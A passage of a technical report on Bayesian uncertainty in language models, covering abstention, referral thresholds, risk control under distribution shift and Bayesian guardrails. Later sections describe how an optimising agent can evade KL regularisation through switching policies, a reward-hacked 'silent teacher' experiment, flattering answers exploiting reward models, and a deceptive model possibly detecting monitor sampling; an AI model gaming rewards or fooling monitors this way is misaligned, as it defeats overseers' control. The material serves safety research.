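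Others in the field reply that researchers have mostly tested Bayesian methods where they matter least, on large datasets with no decisions to make. They expect more benefit when data are scarce and a system must update its beliefs and act on them. Results in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) support the claim about scarce data. With 64 training examples, a temperature-scaled point estimate had an average log loss of 0.539, with wide variation between runs, compared with 0.285 for a temperature-scaled posterior. With 256 examples, the posterior's advantage almost disappeared, with losses of 0.208 for the point estimate and 0.204 for the posterior.

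### Choosing a method

| Access | Extra computation | Output | Error feared | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | One short query | Short answer | Missing fact | Stated confidence, recalibrated on labelled cases |
| Text only | 10–20 more answers | Short answer | Inconsistent guesses | Semantic entropy |
| Text only | Many answers for each claim | Long factual text | A few false claims | Semantic entropy for each claim |
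| Text only | Several rewritten questions | Any | Misread question | Input clarification |
| Text from several developers' models | About 10 answers in total | One correct answer | Confident, repeated mistake | Disagreement between models |
| Token probabilities | Almost none | Short answer or multiple choice | Ordinary mistake | Answer probability or token entropy |
| Hidden states | Training once, then almost none | One fixed task | Mistake like those in labelled examples | Probe |
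| Weights | Training adapters, then several passes | Short answers on a narrow task | Wrong or unfamiliar context | Adapter ensemble or Laplace-LoRA |
| Records of past tasks and outcomes | One small update per message | Task with many steps | Conflicting or repeated evidence | Explicit beliefs about the task |

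## Deciding when a system should act, ask or abstain

For a single choice that minimises expected loss, the spread of the posterior makes no difference. Let ℓ(a, y) be the loss from action a when the outcome is y. Averaging over outcomes and then over predictors gives

expected loss of a = Σ_ν w(ν) Σ_y ν(y) ℓ(a, y) = Σ_y ξ(y) ℓ(a, y)

where w(ν) is the posterior weight of predictor ν and ξ is the posterior predictive distribution. Only the average prediction ξ remains on the right. Two posteriors with the same average therefore recommend the same action, even if the predictors agree in one and contradict each other in the other.

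This objection holds for a single isolated choice. The spread across predictors matters when the system can gather more information before it acts, or when the same mistake would repeat across many uses. It also matters if the operator chooses to guard against the worst plausible predictor, which means evaluating each predictor separately instead of averaging them.

### A thousand runs of one action

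Suppose each run of action X has an independent 1% chance of causing harm. Action Y either causes harm in every run or never does, and there is a 1% chance that it always does. A single run of either action carries a 1% risk of harm.

| Over 1,000 runs | Action X | Action Y |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of harms | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one harm | 99.996% | 1% |
| Chance of more than 20 harms | about 0.15% | 1% |
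| Chance of all 1,000 runs causing harm | practically 0 | 1% |
| Risk in the next run after one safe run | 1% | 0 |

Which action is worse depends on the losses. If a single harm would be a disaster, X is far worse. If the operator can absorb 20 harms but no more, Y is worse. If the losses simply add up and nobody can stop partway, the two are equally bad and the objection still holds.

The decision can change if the operator is able to stop after a trial. Suppose each run adds a benefit of 1 and each harm reduces the total by 200. One run of either action is then worth 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1 on average, so a system that had to decide once for all 1,000 runs would refuse both. One supervised trial of Y shows whether it is harmful. If the operator continues only after a safe trial, the expected total is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × (1 − 200), or about 988. A safe trial of X leaves its risk at 1%, so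 the trial is still worth −1 on average and the system should refuse X.

A 1% risk estimate could mean that each run independently has a 1% chance of causing harm, or that there is a 1% chance that every run will cause harm. A posterior over predictors distinguishes these cases, and most real cases lie between them. If a Beta(1, 99) distribution describes the uncertainty about the harm rate, the average is still 1%, and the chance of at least one harm in 1,000 runs is 91%. It then takes 100 safe trials to halve the estimated rate. Such trials help only if the supervised runs resemble the later, unsupervised ones.

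### The value of a question

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the standard calculation to a system that can question its user. Let b(θ) be the system's belief about what the user wants and U(θ, a) the usefulness of action a if the user wants θ. The value of acting now is that of the best available action:

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

The system then imagines each possible answer to a question, updates its belief, and picks the best action again:

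value of the question = Σ P(answer) × V(b after that answer) − V(b)

The system asks the most valuable question if the question's value exceeds the loss from asking, and otherwise acts. If we replace the user's wishes with predictors, the same formula gives the value of a trial, a database lookup or an expert's opinion.

A question is worth asking only if some answer would change what the system does. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about blending sweets. Correcting an outdated price for glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend the same, so asking about that price gains nothing. Correcting the price of maltose, however, changes the best blend.

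Reducing uncertainty is therefore a poor goal in itself. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this matters using REVOIR, a system in which one language model proposes several readings of a request and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores come from a single model and are not a posterior over predictors. On ambiguous questions, two alternatives that aimed to reduce uncertainty reached similar correctness but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. In simulated cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences when it had examples of other users, while a model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, because acting then also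 produced information.

Dong and colleagues also used a single model's stated probabilities. In a guessing game that mixed animals (worth 1 point) with medical diagnoses (worth 10), they compared their method with confidence thresholds and fixed numbers of questions, each tuned to the task. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, their method scored 5.01 and the best alternative scored 3.65. At a penalty of 0.10, their method scored 1.38 and the best alternative 2.28. At 0.20, their method scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored 0. The method apparently overvalued questions when the penalty was high. Poor calibration may be the reason, since the stated probabilities were less reliable for the diagnoses, which accounted for most of the points.

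Both studies relied on simulated users, who may be too helpful. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator who knows the missing facts. After a wrong plan, they left out the fact that would correct it in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator.

Tang and colleagues then built a more realistic simulated operator and tested whether four recent models would identify the valuable questions without an uncertainty score to guide them. The 43 tasks involved planning things such as routes and rosters, and a solver computed how much each missing fact mattered. The models' first plans were impossible to carry out on 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they received every fact at the start. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan, and 32% to 41% of similar-sounding facts that did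 not. Recent models thus do little on their own to work out which questions are worth asking, which is a reason to build that calculation into the surrounding system.

### From losses to a threshold

A practical procedure has five steps.

1. State the losses for a wrong action and for a referral, including the reviewer's own mistakes.
2. Compute what a question, lookup or trial would be worth, and skip it if no result would change the action.
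3. Choose the threshold on held-out cases with known answers.
4. Cap the rate of referrals at what the reviewers can handle.
5. Monitor for drift, and repeat step 3 when the cases change.

Operators need to state the losses because models otherwise apply their own. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that scoring mistakes and abstentions the same encourages guessing. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 38.6%. If a right answer carries no loss, this threshold makes sense only if a mistake is about 1.6 times as bad as an abstention. Few operators would choose that ratio for medical or legal questions. Putting a threshold in the prompt partly worked, but a one-point rise in confidence offset only about 0.66 points of the instructed threshold. Both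 results concern a single model's confidence.

Suppose that a wrong action carries a loss of 10 and a reviewer's time a loss of 1. If the reviewer is wrong 2% of the time, the expected loss from a referral is 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.2. If the system would be wrong with probability p, the expected loss from acting is 10p, so it should act when p is below 12% and refer the case otherwise.

These costs also determine when disagreement between predictors is worth resolving. If two equally weighted predictors give error probabilities of 2% and 22%, the average is 12%, and acting and referring have the same expected cost of 1.2. With a test that identified the right predictor, the system would act at an expected cost of 0.2 half the time and refer at a cost of 1.2 the other half. This would lower the average cost to 0.7, so the test is worth up to 0.5. If the error probabilities are instead 30% and 50%,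 referral is best whichever predictor is right, so the test is worth nothing even though the gap is still 20 percentage points.

The threshold has to come from data because a disagreement score in nats is not an error probability. Suppose the operator fixes the limits of four disagreement bands in advance, then sorts 1,000 held-out cases into them.

| Disagreement | Cases | Errors if the system acts | Total cost of acting | Total cost of referring |
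|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 600 | 12 (2%) | 120 | 720 |
| Low | 200 | 16 (8%) | 160 | 240 |
| High | 100 | 20 (20%) | 200 | 120 |
| Highest | 100 | 40 (40%) | 400 | 120 |

Referring the top two bands gives the lowest total, 520, compared with 880 for acting on everything and 1,200 for referring everything. If the reviewers can take only 10% of cases, the system should refer only the highest band, which raises the total to 600. Enough reviewing capacity to refer both bands would lower the total by 80. When some mistakes are more serious than others, the system should refer the cases where review is expected to reduce the total most, which are not always the most uncertain ones.

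Exceeding the cap overloads reviewers, who then make more mistakes. If their error rate rose from 2% to 8%, a referral would cost 1.8 and the threshold would rise from 12% to 18%.

### Deferral and abstention in practice

In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) studied agents that hand difficult steps to a larger model. A small model chooses each action, and the large one takes over when the average negative log probability of the action's tokens exceeds a threshold. This signal comes from a single model. They set the threshold on 100 separate episodes, aiming for an average of five referrals per episode, and tested it on 400 household tasks in ALFWorld.

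| Agent | Tasks completed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Qwen3-80B, random steps referred to GPT-5.2 | 77.0% | $14.15 |
| Qwen3-80B, uncertain steps referred to GPT-5.2 | 80.8% | $16.25 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | $45.21 |

Referring about 15% of steps from the small model to the large one matched the large model's performance at roughly a third of its cost. But referring steps at random achieved about 70% of the improvement over the small model. Using the uncertainty score to choose the steps added 3.8 points over random referral. That is not much more than the sampling error, although the score did better than random referral in every combination of models and environments.

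In ALFWorld, the referrals came mostly late in the episodes, as the small model got deeper into failing runs. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* argues that the useful quantity is how much stepping in now would change the outcome, rather than how likely the run is to fail. Late in a failing run, stepping in may change little.

A developer can also train a model to abstain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared this with training the model only to answer correctly, then using an external threshold to withhold low-confidence answers. They tested both approaches on factual questions, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The best confidence signal overall came from a probe on the model's hidden states, which again uses a single model.

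Zhang and colleagues set the external threshold so that both systems in each comparison answered the same share of questions. Averaged over models and datasets, the error rate was 1.5 points lower with the external threshold than with TruthRL, the strongest of three abstention-training methods, and 8 to 9 points lower than with the other two. The external threshold did better than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons.

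Training with TruthRL to abstain mostly improved the model's answers, not its choice of which to withhold. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the original model would have got 84.3% wrong, compared with 84.6% of those declined by a semantic entropy threshold on the original model. The threshold is also easier to adjust when the losses change. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, the share of questions it answered varied by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings.

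### What risk control guarantees

An error rate measured on held-out cases may be low by luck. Conformal risk control and related methods choose a threshold that allows for this. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, describes a version that starts with the strictest threshold and relaxes it step by step. At each step it takes the n calibration cases on which the system would act and adds a margin to their observed error rate:

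upper limit = observed error rate + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

The procedure stops at the first threshold whose upper limit exceeds the target. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold that passed keeps the true error rate among accepted cases at or below the target. This holds for any uncertainty score, however poor, provided the calibration cases and future cases are drawn independently from the same distribution.

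Suppose the target in the worked example is 10% and δ = 0.1. The upper limit is 7.0% for the lowest band alone, 7.8% for the lowest two and 9.4% for the lowest three. Acting on everything raises it to 12.7%, which exceeds the target. The guarantee therefore permits the system to act on 900 cases, but the stated losses favour acting on 800. The target restricts which thresholds are allowed, and the losses determine the best one among them. A target of 5% would fail even for the lowest band, where the observed error rate is 2%. Certifying that band at 5% would take about 1,700 cases in it with the same error rate, though tighter formulas need fewer.

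The original form of conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee. As *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) explains, it limits the risk on average over possible calibration sets, so the risk at a threshold chosen from one particular set can still exceed the target. Neither form guarantees anything about an individual answer.

Some error targets also require the system to abstain often. If a model is wrong on a share μ of cases and the target error rate among answered cases is α, the system must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all cases, even if it abstains only when the model is wrong. With 42% errors and a target of 10%, that is about 36%. Better uncertainty estimates can bring the abstention rate closer to this minimum, but not below it.

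Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets of 20% or lower. The scores were all single-model signals, such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. The best of three formulas certified a threshold in only 80 of the 716, mainly because the models were wrong too often. None of those 80 exceeded its target on the test data in the main run.

### When the cases change

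The guarantee depends on future cases resembling the calibration cases, and a change in the mix of easy and hard cases alone can break it. Suppose a system makes errors on 2% of the easy cases it accepts and 30% of the hard ones. Its overall error rate is 4.8% if a tenth of the accepted cases are hard and 16% if half are, even though its error rate on each kind is unchanged.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested this with a score based on one model's token probabilities. When the mix shifted towards hard cases, a single global threshold exceeded its risk budget in 31% to 39% of trials. Separate thresholds for each group stayed at or near the budget, but they lead to fewer answers because each group has less calibration data. In a related comparison without that shift, thresholds set by domain and difficulty reduced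 the share of cases answered from 85% to 48%.

The share of all cases that end in a wrong answer can rise by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If the operator allows wrong answers in 5% of cases and the distance is 0.1, the share could reach 15%. The bound helps explain the danger of a shift, but the operator rarely knows the distance in advance and so can rarely use the bound to guarantee an error rate.

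When Kotte set a threshold on one dataset and applied it to another, the error rate exceeded its 10% target in 14 of 16 trials. The models were wrong on at least 40% of the new cases, so meeting the target required abstaining on at least a third of them. A method that adjusted its threshold as results came in also missed the target 14 times. But the rule as printed lowers the required confidence after a mistake, which makes the system answer more often. Unless this is a misprint, the result is little evidence against adaptive thresholds in general.

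In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on small Qwen3 models that choose from a list of options. They certified thresholds for a 10% error rate, then changed the subject matter, the frequency of each answer or the options themselves. Nine changed environments and three training seeds gave 27 tests per model.

| Score | 0.6-billion-parameter model: targets missed | 4-billion-parameter model: targets missed |
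|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen option | 15 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
| Error risk learned from several uncertainty signals | 5 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

Both scores come from a single model. The learned score used the number of options and the gap between the top two, which probably helped its threshold work on tasks with more options. But no threshold made the choices reliable on the hardest tasks. Even among the 5% of choices it was most confident in, the smaller model was wrong 30% to 60% of the time on bank queries with 77 possible intents and financial news with 20 topics.

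None of these studies tested disagreement between sampled predictors. This disagreement could rank unfamiliar cases better, as it did for French text in the translation experiments, but the formal guarantee would still not hold once the distribution changed.

Monitoring therefore has to cover more than the uncertainty score. Saeed and colleagues compared how often each answer was predicted in windows of 50 cases with how often it had been predicted earlier. This test detected 95% to 99% of changes in how often each answer was correct, while monitors of confidence and of the inputs missed them.

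Operators also need to know whether the withheld answers would have been correct. Kotte proves that if outcomes are observed only when the system answers, no method can guarantee its error rate under arbitrary change and still answer some of the time. This is because the only way to find out whether answering has become safe is to answer while it may still be unsafe. When outcomes were available for every case, a monitor that abstained whenever it could not certify the error rate met the target in all 16 transfers that had caused trouble.

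Referring a case to a reviewer provides this information if the system records its own proposed answer alongside the reviewer's. Accepted cases also need random audits. These checks assume that the score does not influence which cases arrive. That assumption fails when an optimiser searches for actions that score as safe but are not.

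## Using the posterior to restrain an optimising agent

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to earn a high reward, a number that is usually an imperfect measure of what its developers want. An agent that searches hard enough may find behaviour that earns a high reward but nobody wanted. A common precaution is to keep the agent's behaviour close to that of a base model that imitates trusted behaviour, such as a language model trained on human text.

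KL regularisation measures how far the agent is from the base model using the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ β), where π is the agent's distribution over actions and β is the base model's. Developers either subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward or set a limit on it. If the agent always takes the same action a, the divergence is −ln β(a). This is 13.8 nats if the base model gives that action a probability of one in a million, and infinite if it gives the action zero probability. Over a sequence of actions, the total divergence is the sum of the expected divergences at each step.

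Limits on other measures of distance give less protection. A limit of 0.1 on total variation distance would let an agent move 10% of its probability to an action that the base model never takes. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only actions that maximise the expected reward become more likely, even if the base model perfectly copies the trusted behaviour.

### Why imitation leaves room for untrusted acts

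KL regularisation works well if the base model is the trusted behaviour itself. In practice the base model only predicts that behaviour, and Cohen and colleagues argued in 2024 that KL regularisation can then fail to restrain the agent.

Suppose that the trusted demonstrator never takes a certain action and the base model gives it a probability of 0.5%. The base model is a good imitation, since the divergence from the demonstrator to the base model is only 0.005 nats. Yet an agent that took the action every time would have a divergence of 5.3 nats from the base model, but an infinite divergence from the demonstrator.

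A careful predictor can't avoid such errors in a new situation, because what the demonstrator would do there is still uncertain. Suppose two equally weighted predictors assign the probabilities (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) to three acts. Their average is (0.65, 0.15, 0.2). If the first predictor is right, the demonstrator would never take the third act, but the agent's penalty for always choosing it is only −ln 0.2, or 1.61 nats.

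The penalty can fall further after the first step, because the mixture treats the agent's own actions as evidence about the demonstrator. In the earlier example with "always A" and "always B", suppose the demonstrator is "always A". An agent that outputs B incurs a penalty of 0.69 nats on the first token. The mixture then predicts B with certainty, so the agent can output B forever with no further penalty.

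### Theorem 1 and the limits of more data

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for Solomonoff induction, where each extra bit of program length halves a predictor's prior weight. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x, and let ξ be the mixture. Theorem 1 concerns the moment when some event E happens for the first time. For any reward target v below the maximum, there is a policy that beats the target and whose total divergence from ξ, over all its remaining actions, is less than

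Δ = K(reward function) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(history)) + d bits

The third term is the length of a number that the policy search needs, and a suitable choice of v can keep that number short. The constant d covers fixed code, such as the search procedure, and does not depend on the event, the time or the number of actions still to come.

The proof constructs predictors that behave normally until the event and then switch.

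1. Take any program in the mixture. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until E happens and afterwards predicts the high-reward policy. This takes at most Δ extra bits.
2. The second program's prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the first's.
3. Until E happens, both programs give the data the same probability, so the ratio of their weights never changes.
4. When E happens, the modified programs together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the posterior. The mixture therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-reward policy gives it, which limits the cost to Δ bits.

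If Δ were 100 bits, the agent could follow the high-reward policy for the rest of its life using 69 nats in total. Over a million actions, that averages 0.00007 nats per action.

More training data barely helps, because of step 3. However much trusted behaviour the mixture is trained on, none of it distinguishes a normal program from its modified version. More data helps only by using up simple events, since an event that has already happened can no longer trigger the switch. But there are always simple events still to come, such as reaching time step 10^100, which takes very few symbols to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent could imitate the base model until such an event, using none of its budget, and then use all of it.

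The theorem proves that a policy with a small KL penalty exists, but training might not find it. A neural network might also give these switching policies much less probability than Solomonoff induction does. Cohen and colleagues separately assume, based on earlier work, that high rewards are dangerous. Still, the result means we can't assume that a better Bayesian imitation would make KL regularisation safe.

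### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model from 2023. The agent played a teacher in a chat and Mixtral played the student. A separate classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Unmodified Mixtral also served as the base model. Each conversation had 256 tokens and a fixed total KL budget, and the researchers designed the agent so that it could not exceed this budget. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

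An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty replies, and the student then did the same. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation and so earned more reward. With 10 nats, it could not force silence but moved towards it with moderate success. The agent used most of its nats in the first few replies. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, much as the A/B mixture predicts more Bs after the first one.

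A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base model does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had written "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, Mixtral gave silence more probability than its training data justified, and the agent exploited the difference.

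GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of conversations and judged unmodified Mixtral the better teacher 85% of the time against the 10-nat agent and 89% against the 20-nat agent. The researchers also doubled the length of the conversations while keeping the total budget the same, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty replies remained about as frequent with the 10-nat budget and became more frequent with the 20-nat budget. A low divergence per token therefore gives little assurance that an agent will behave well, and developers should monitor the total divergence.

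The experiment shows that an optimiser can lock a base model into a simple pattern for a small, one-off penalty. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment does not test whether high-reward policies are generally simple, because silence is simple whether or not it earns reward. Mixtral is also not an explicit Bayesian mixture, and a silent teacher is a mild failure.

### Replacing the average with the minimum

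The proposed remedy uses an existing imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* for settings where a single mistake can't be undone by starting again. At each step, the imitator does the following.

1. Rank the predictors by posterior weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it.
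2. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept predictors gives it.
3. These probabilities usually sum to less than 1. With the remaining probability, ask the demonstrator to choose.

If both predictors from the three-act example stay in the set, the results are as follows.

| | First act | Second act | Third act | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | – |
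| Predictor 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | – |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |

The third act now has an infinite KL penalty, which exceeds any finite budget. With equal weights, both predictors stay in the set whenever α is at most 0.5.

The guarantee depends on the true demonstrator being one of the predictors. If the demonstrator's prior weight is w and α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ the demonstrator stays in the set forever. The minimum over the set then never exceeds the demonstrator's probability for any action, so an agent that stays within a KL budget relative to the minimum also stays within it relative to the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as going from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

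The imitator asks for help less often as it learns. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if one cubes the probability of asking at each step and adds up the cubes over all time, the expected total is at most

(number of actions) × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

The bound is finite but very loose. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, it is about 4.8 trillion, so the imitator could ask at every step for trillions of steps without exceeding it. A second bound guarantees that events which are very unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator. With the same numbers, however, it is uninformative even for a single step unless the event's probability under the demonstrator is below roughly 10^(−7,300).

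The imitator did far better than these bounds in a toy example. It used about half a million candidate predictors to imitate a travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients. Each run had 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. This was an easy case because the true predictor was among the candidates, which all had the same simple form.

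An agent regularised to the minimum must be allowed to stop, and could then hand the choice to a person, because sometimes every action will incur too large a penalty. Nobody has tested this on a language model, because nobody knows how to approximate the set of plausible predictors well enough. Cohen and colleagues suggest an ensemble as a possible step but are reluctant to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is good reason to think it covers every important possibility. Networks with shared training often make the same errors, and the minimum of ten nearly identical predictions is hardly lower than their average. The method would also limit an agent to actions that people might take, which could rule out some superhuman solutions.

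### Taking the lowest of several reward scores

The same caution can apply to the reward. In language model training, the reward usually comes from a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an answer. In 2023, Gao and colleagues studied the weakness of reward models using a "real" reward and a simpler proxy that closely agreed with it on the base model's usual output. According to Cohen and colleagues, the real reward rose at first and then fell as training on the proxy took the agent further from the base model, an effect known as over-optimisation.

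An ensemble of reward models could help restrain the agent by taking the lowest score any model gives each answer. Suppose three reward models give a plain answer 6, 7 and 6, and a flattering one 9, 8 and 3. The plain answer wins by 6 to 3 on the lowest score, although it would lose by 6.3 to 6.7 on the average.

Using the lowest score works here only because the third model gives the flattering answer a low score. If it shared the others' bias and scored that answer 8, the flattering answer would also win on lowest score, by 8 to 6. Shared errors matter more under optimisation because the agent searches through many answers and training favours those that every member overrates. Reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained model probably share more errors than separately pretrained ones, since pairs of language model adapters with a common base lost at least half of their disagreement. A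 KL limit is still useful alongside the ensemble because it restricts how far the agent can search.

### Bounding harm with a cautious hypothesis

Requiring an agent to imitate is restrictive when the aim is only to prevent harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the agent propose any action and rejects those whose risk may be too high. The true risk is unknown because it depends on which theory of the world is right. Averaging the risk over the posterior can underestimate it if the right theory has little weight so far, so the method searches for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic. The example below compares three theories about one proposed action.

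| | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.70 | 2% | 0.014 |
| Theory 2 | 0.25 | 30% | 0.075 |
| Theory 3 | 0.05 | 90% | 0.045 |

The posterior average is the sum of the products, or 13.4%.

Their first bound assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution (i.i.d.). Its risk estimate is the harm probability of the theory with the largest product, here 30% from Theory 2. With enough data, the true theory has the largest weight. Another theory can then have a larger product only if it predicts more harm, so the estimate is at least as high as the true risk. The proof requires that the true theory be in a countable class with nonzero prior weight and that the theories in the class all be different distributions.

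The bound holds only after some unknown amount of data. If Theory 3 is true but the data have not yet favoured it, the estimate of 30% is far below the true risk of 90%.

An agent's observations are not i.i.d., because its actions influence them and its behaviour changes as it learns. The second bound therefore reuses the imitator's set of plausible predictors and takes the highest harm probability that any of them gives. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds at every time step and for every action. In the example, the bound is 90% with α = 0.04, which keeps all three theories in the set, and 30% with α = 0.1, which excludes Theory 3. If Theory 1 is true, the actual risk is 2%, so both settings are very cautious.

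Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a simulated game with ten actions. Each action's average reward depended on ten hidden yes-or-no settings, so there were 1,024 equally likely theories. Any reward above the best action's average caused an explosion that ended the game, so the best action had a 50% chance of exploding each time. The researchers ran 10,000 games of up to 25 steps for each guardrail, a check that blocks actions whose estimated risk exceeds a limit.

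With α near 1, the second bound's guardrail rarely blocked anything and the agent usually died early. With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail based on the ordinary posterior average. The first bound, whose assumptions did not hold here, was also very conservative.

The experiment therefore shows no clear practical advantage over the average. The average did well, with no deaths when the limit was strict. But the game was a favourable case for averaging, because the class contained the true theory, the exact posterior was easy to compute, and all the theories started with equal weight. The theorem's guarantee holds only when α is below 1/1,024, which favours the cautious settings. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed fairly many deaths when the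 limit was 10% per step, because a 10% risk repeated 25 times compounds to 93%.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero is developing a larger system based on these ideas. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), Scientist AI was originally proposed as a model without goals of its own, trained from scratch to approximate a posterior over theories. It could help with research or act as a guardrail for other AI systems.

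*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more detailed design, in which a predictor estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. The training data label most text as a claim by a particular source, and the predictor must infer separately whether the claim is true. This should keep it from simply repeating what people say. The design forbids rewarding the predictor during training for what happens after someone uses its answers, so training gives it no direct reason to steer events.

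A guardrail then compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds it:

increase = logit P(harm | release) − logit P(harm | withhold), where logit p = ln[p/(1 − p)]

The check withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set limit. Raising the risk from 1% to 2% gives an increase of 0.70, and raising it from 0.01% to 1% gives 4.6. The check uses the posterior average rather than the most pessimistic plausible theory, so its safety margin has to come from the limit. In the three-theory example, it would start from 13.4%, whereas the earlier bounds gave 30% or 90%.

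The central theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would underestimate harm so consistently that the guardrail let serious harm through. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues group predictors by training loss and prove that, at every step of training,

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss group at random initialisation. C is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most R times C, or one in a million.

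The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. For R, the paper gives the example of a guardrail for a mental health chatbot. To cause severe harm, the predictor might have to miss the danger in 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each miss had a probability of 1% and all were independent, the chance of all 10,000 misses would be 10^(−20,000). The paper calls this figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the misses could all come from one wrong belief about what harms people, and in that extreme case the probability would be 1%.

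The claim about C is that if training never rewards consequences, nothing in it favours dangerous predictors. This is plausible, but dangerous predictors could share some other feature that training favours. The paper suggests looking for dangerous predictors among networks with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

The paper reports no experiments. LawZero stresses that the argument covers only a predictor that develops hidden goals, not deliberate misuse or isolated honest mistakes. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models.

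LawZero has also reported that language models can detect dropout or Gaussian noise applied to their activations, which matters for methods that create several predictors by perturbing one. Its researchers perturbed a model's activations while it read one sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. A deceptive model might therefore recognise when a monitor is sampling it and behave differently, though this remains speculation.

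### What the guarantees require

All these guarantees assume that the true demonstrator or theory is in the class. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that this is often unrealistic, because no computational model matches a person exactly. They hope a close approximation is enough but do not prove it. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior never settles in the earlier case of a balanced source and two opposite biases.

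The obvious response is to use a broader class, and the Scientist AI paper does this by allowing any theory that language, mathematics or computer code can express. But a broader class makes caution harder to control. If describing the truth takes 100 bits, its prior weight is about 10^(−30), and for 90% confidence α must be below about 10^(−31). An α that small admits a broad set of theories, which could include "everything was safe until today, and every action is harmful from now on". Past data can't rule out such a theory, for the same reason that they can't rule out the switching programs in Theorem 1. An optimiser can exploit those switching programs when the predictor averages over theories, and similar programs could make a cautious guardrail block every action.

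Asking for help is the best answer to this problem. When predictors disagree about what the demonstrator would do, the demonstrator's choice provides evidence against those that were wrong. A guardrail that only refuses gets no evidence about whether the action was safe, so the pessimistic theory keeps its weight. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest adding a mentor who demonstrates harmless actions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda suggest starting with a period in which the demonstrator makes every choice. If half the predictors confidently make the wrong prediction at a step, the weight of the true one nearly doubles, so a short period can help a lot. It helps much less when the rival predictors differ from the true one only in rare situations.

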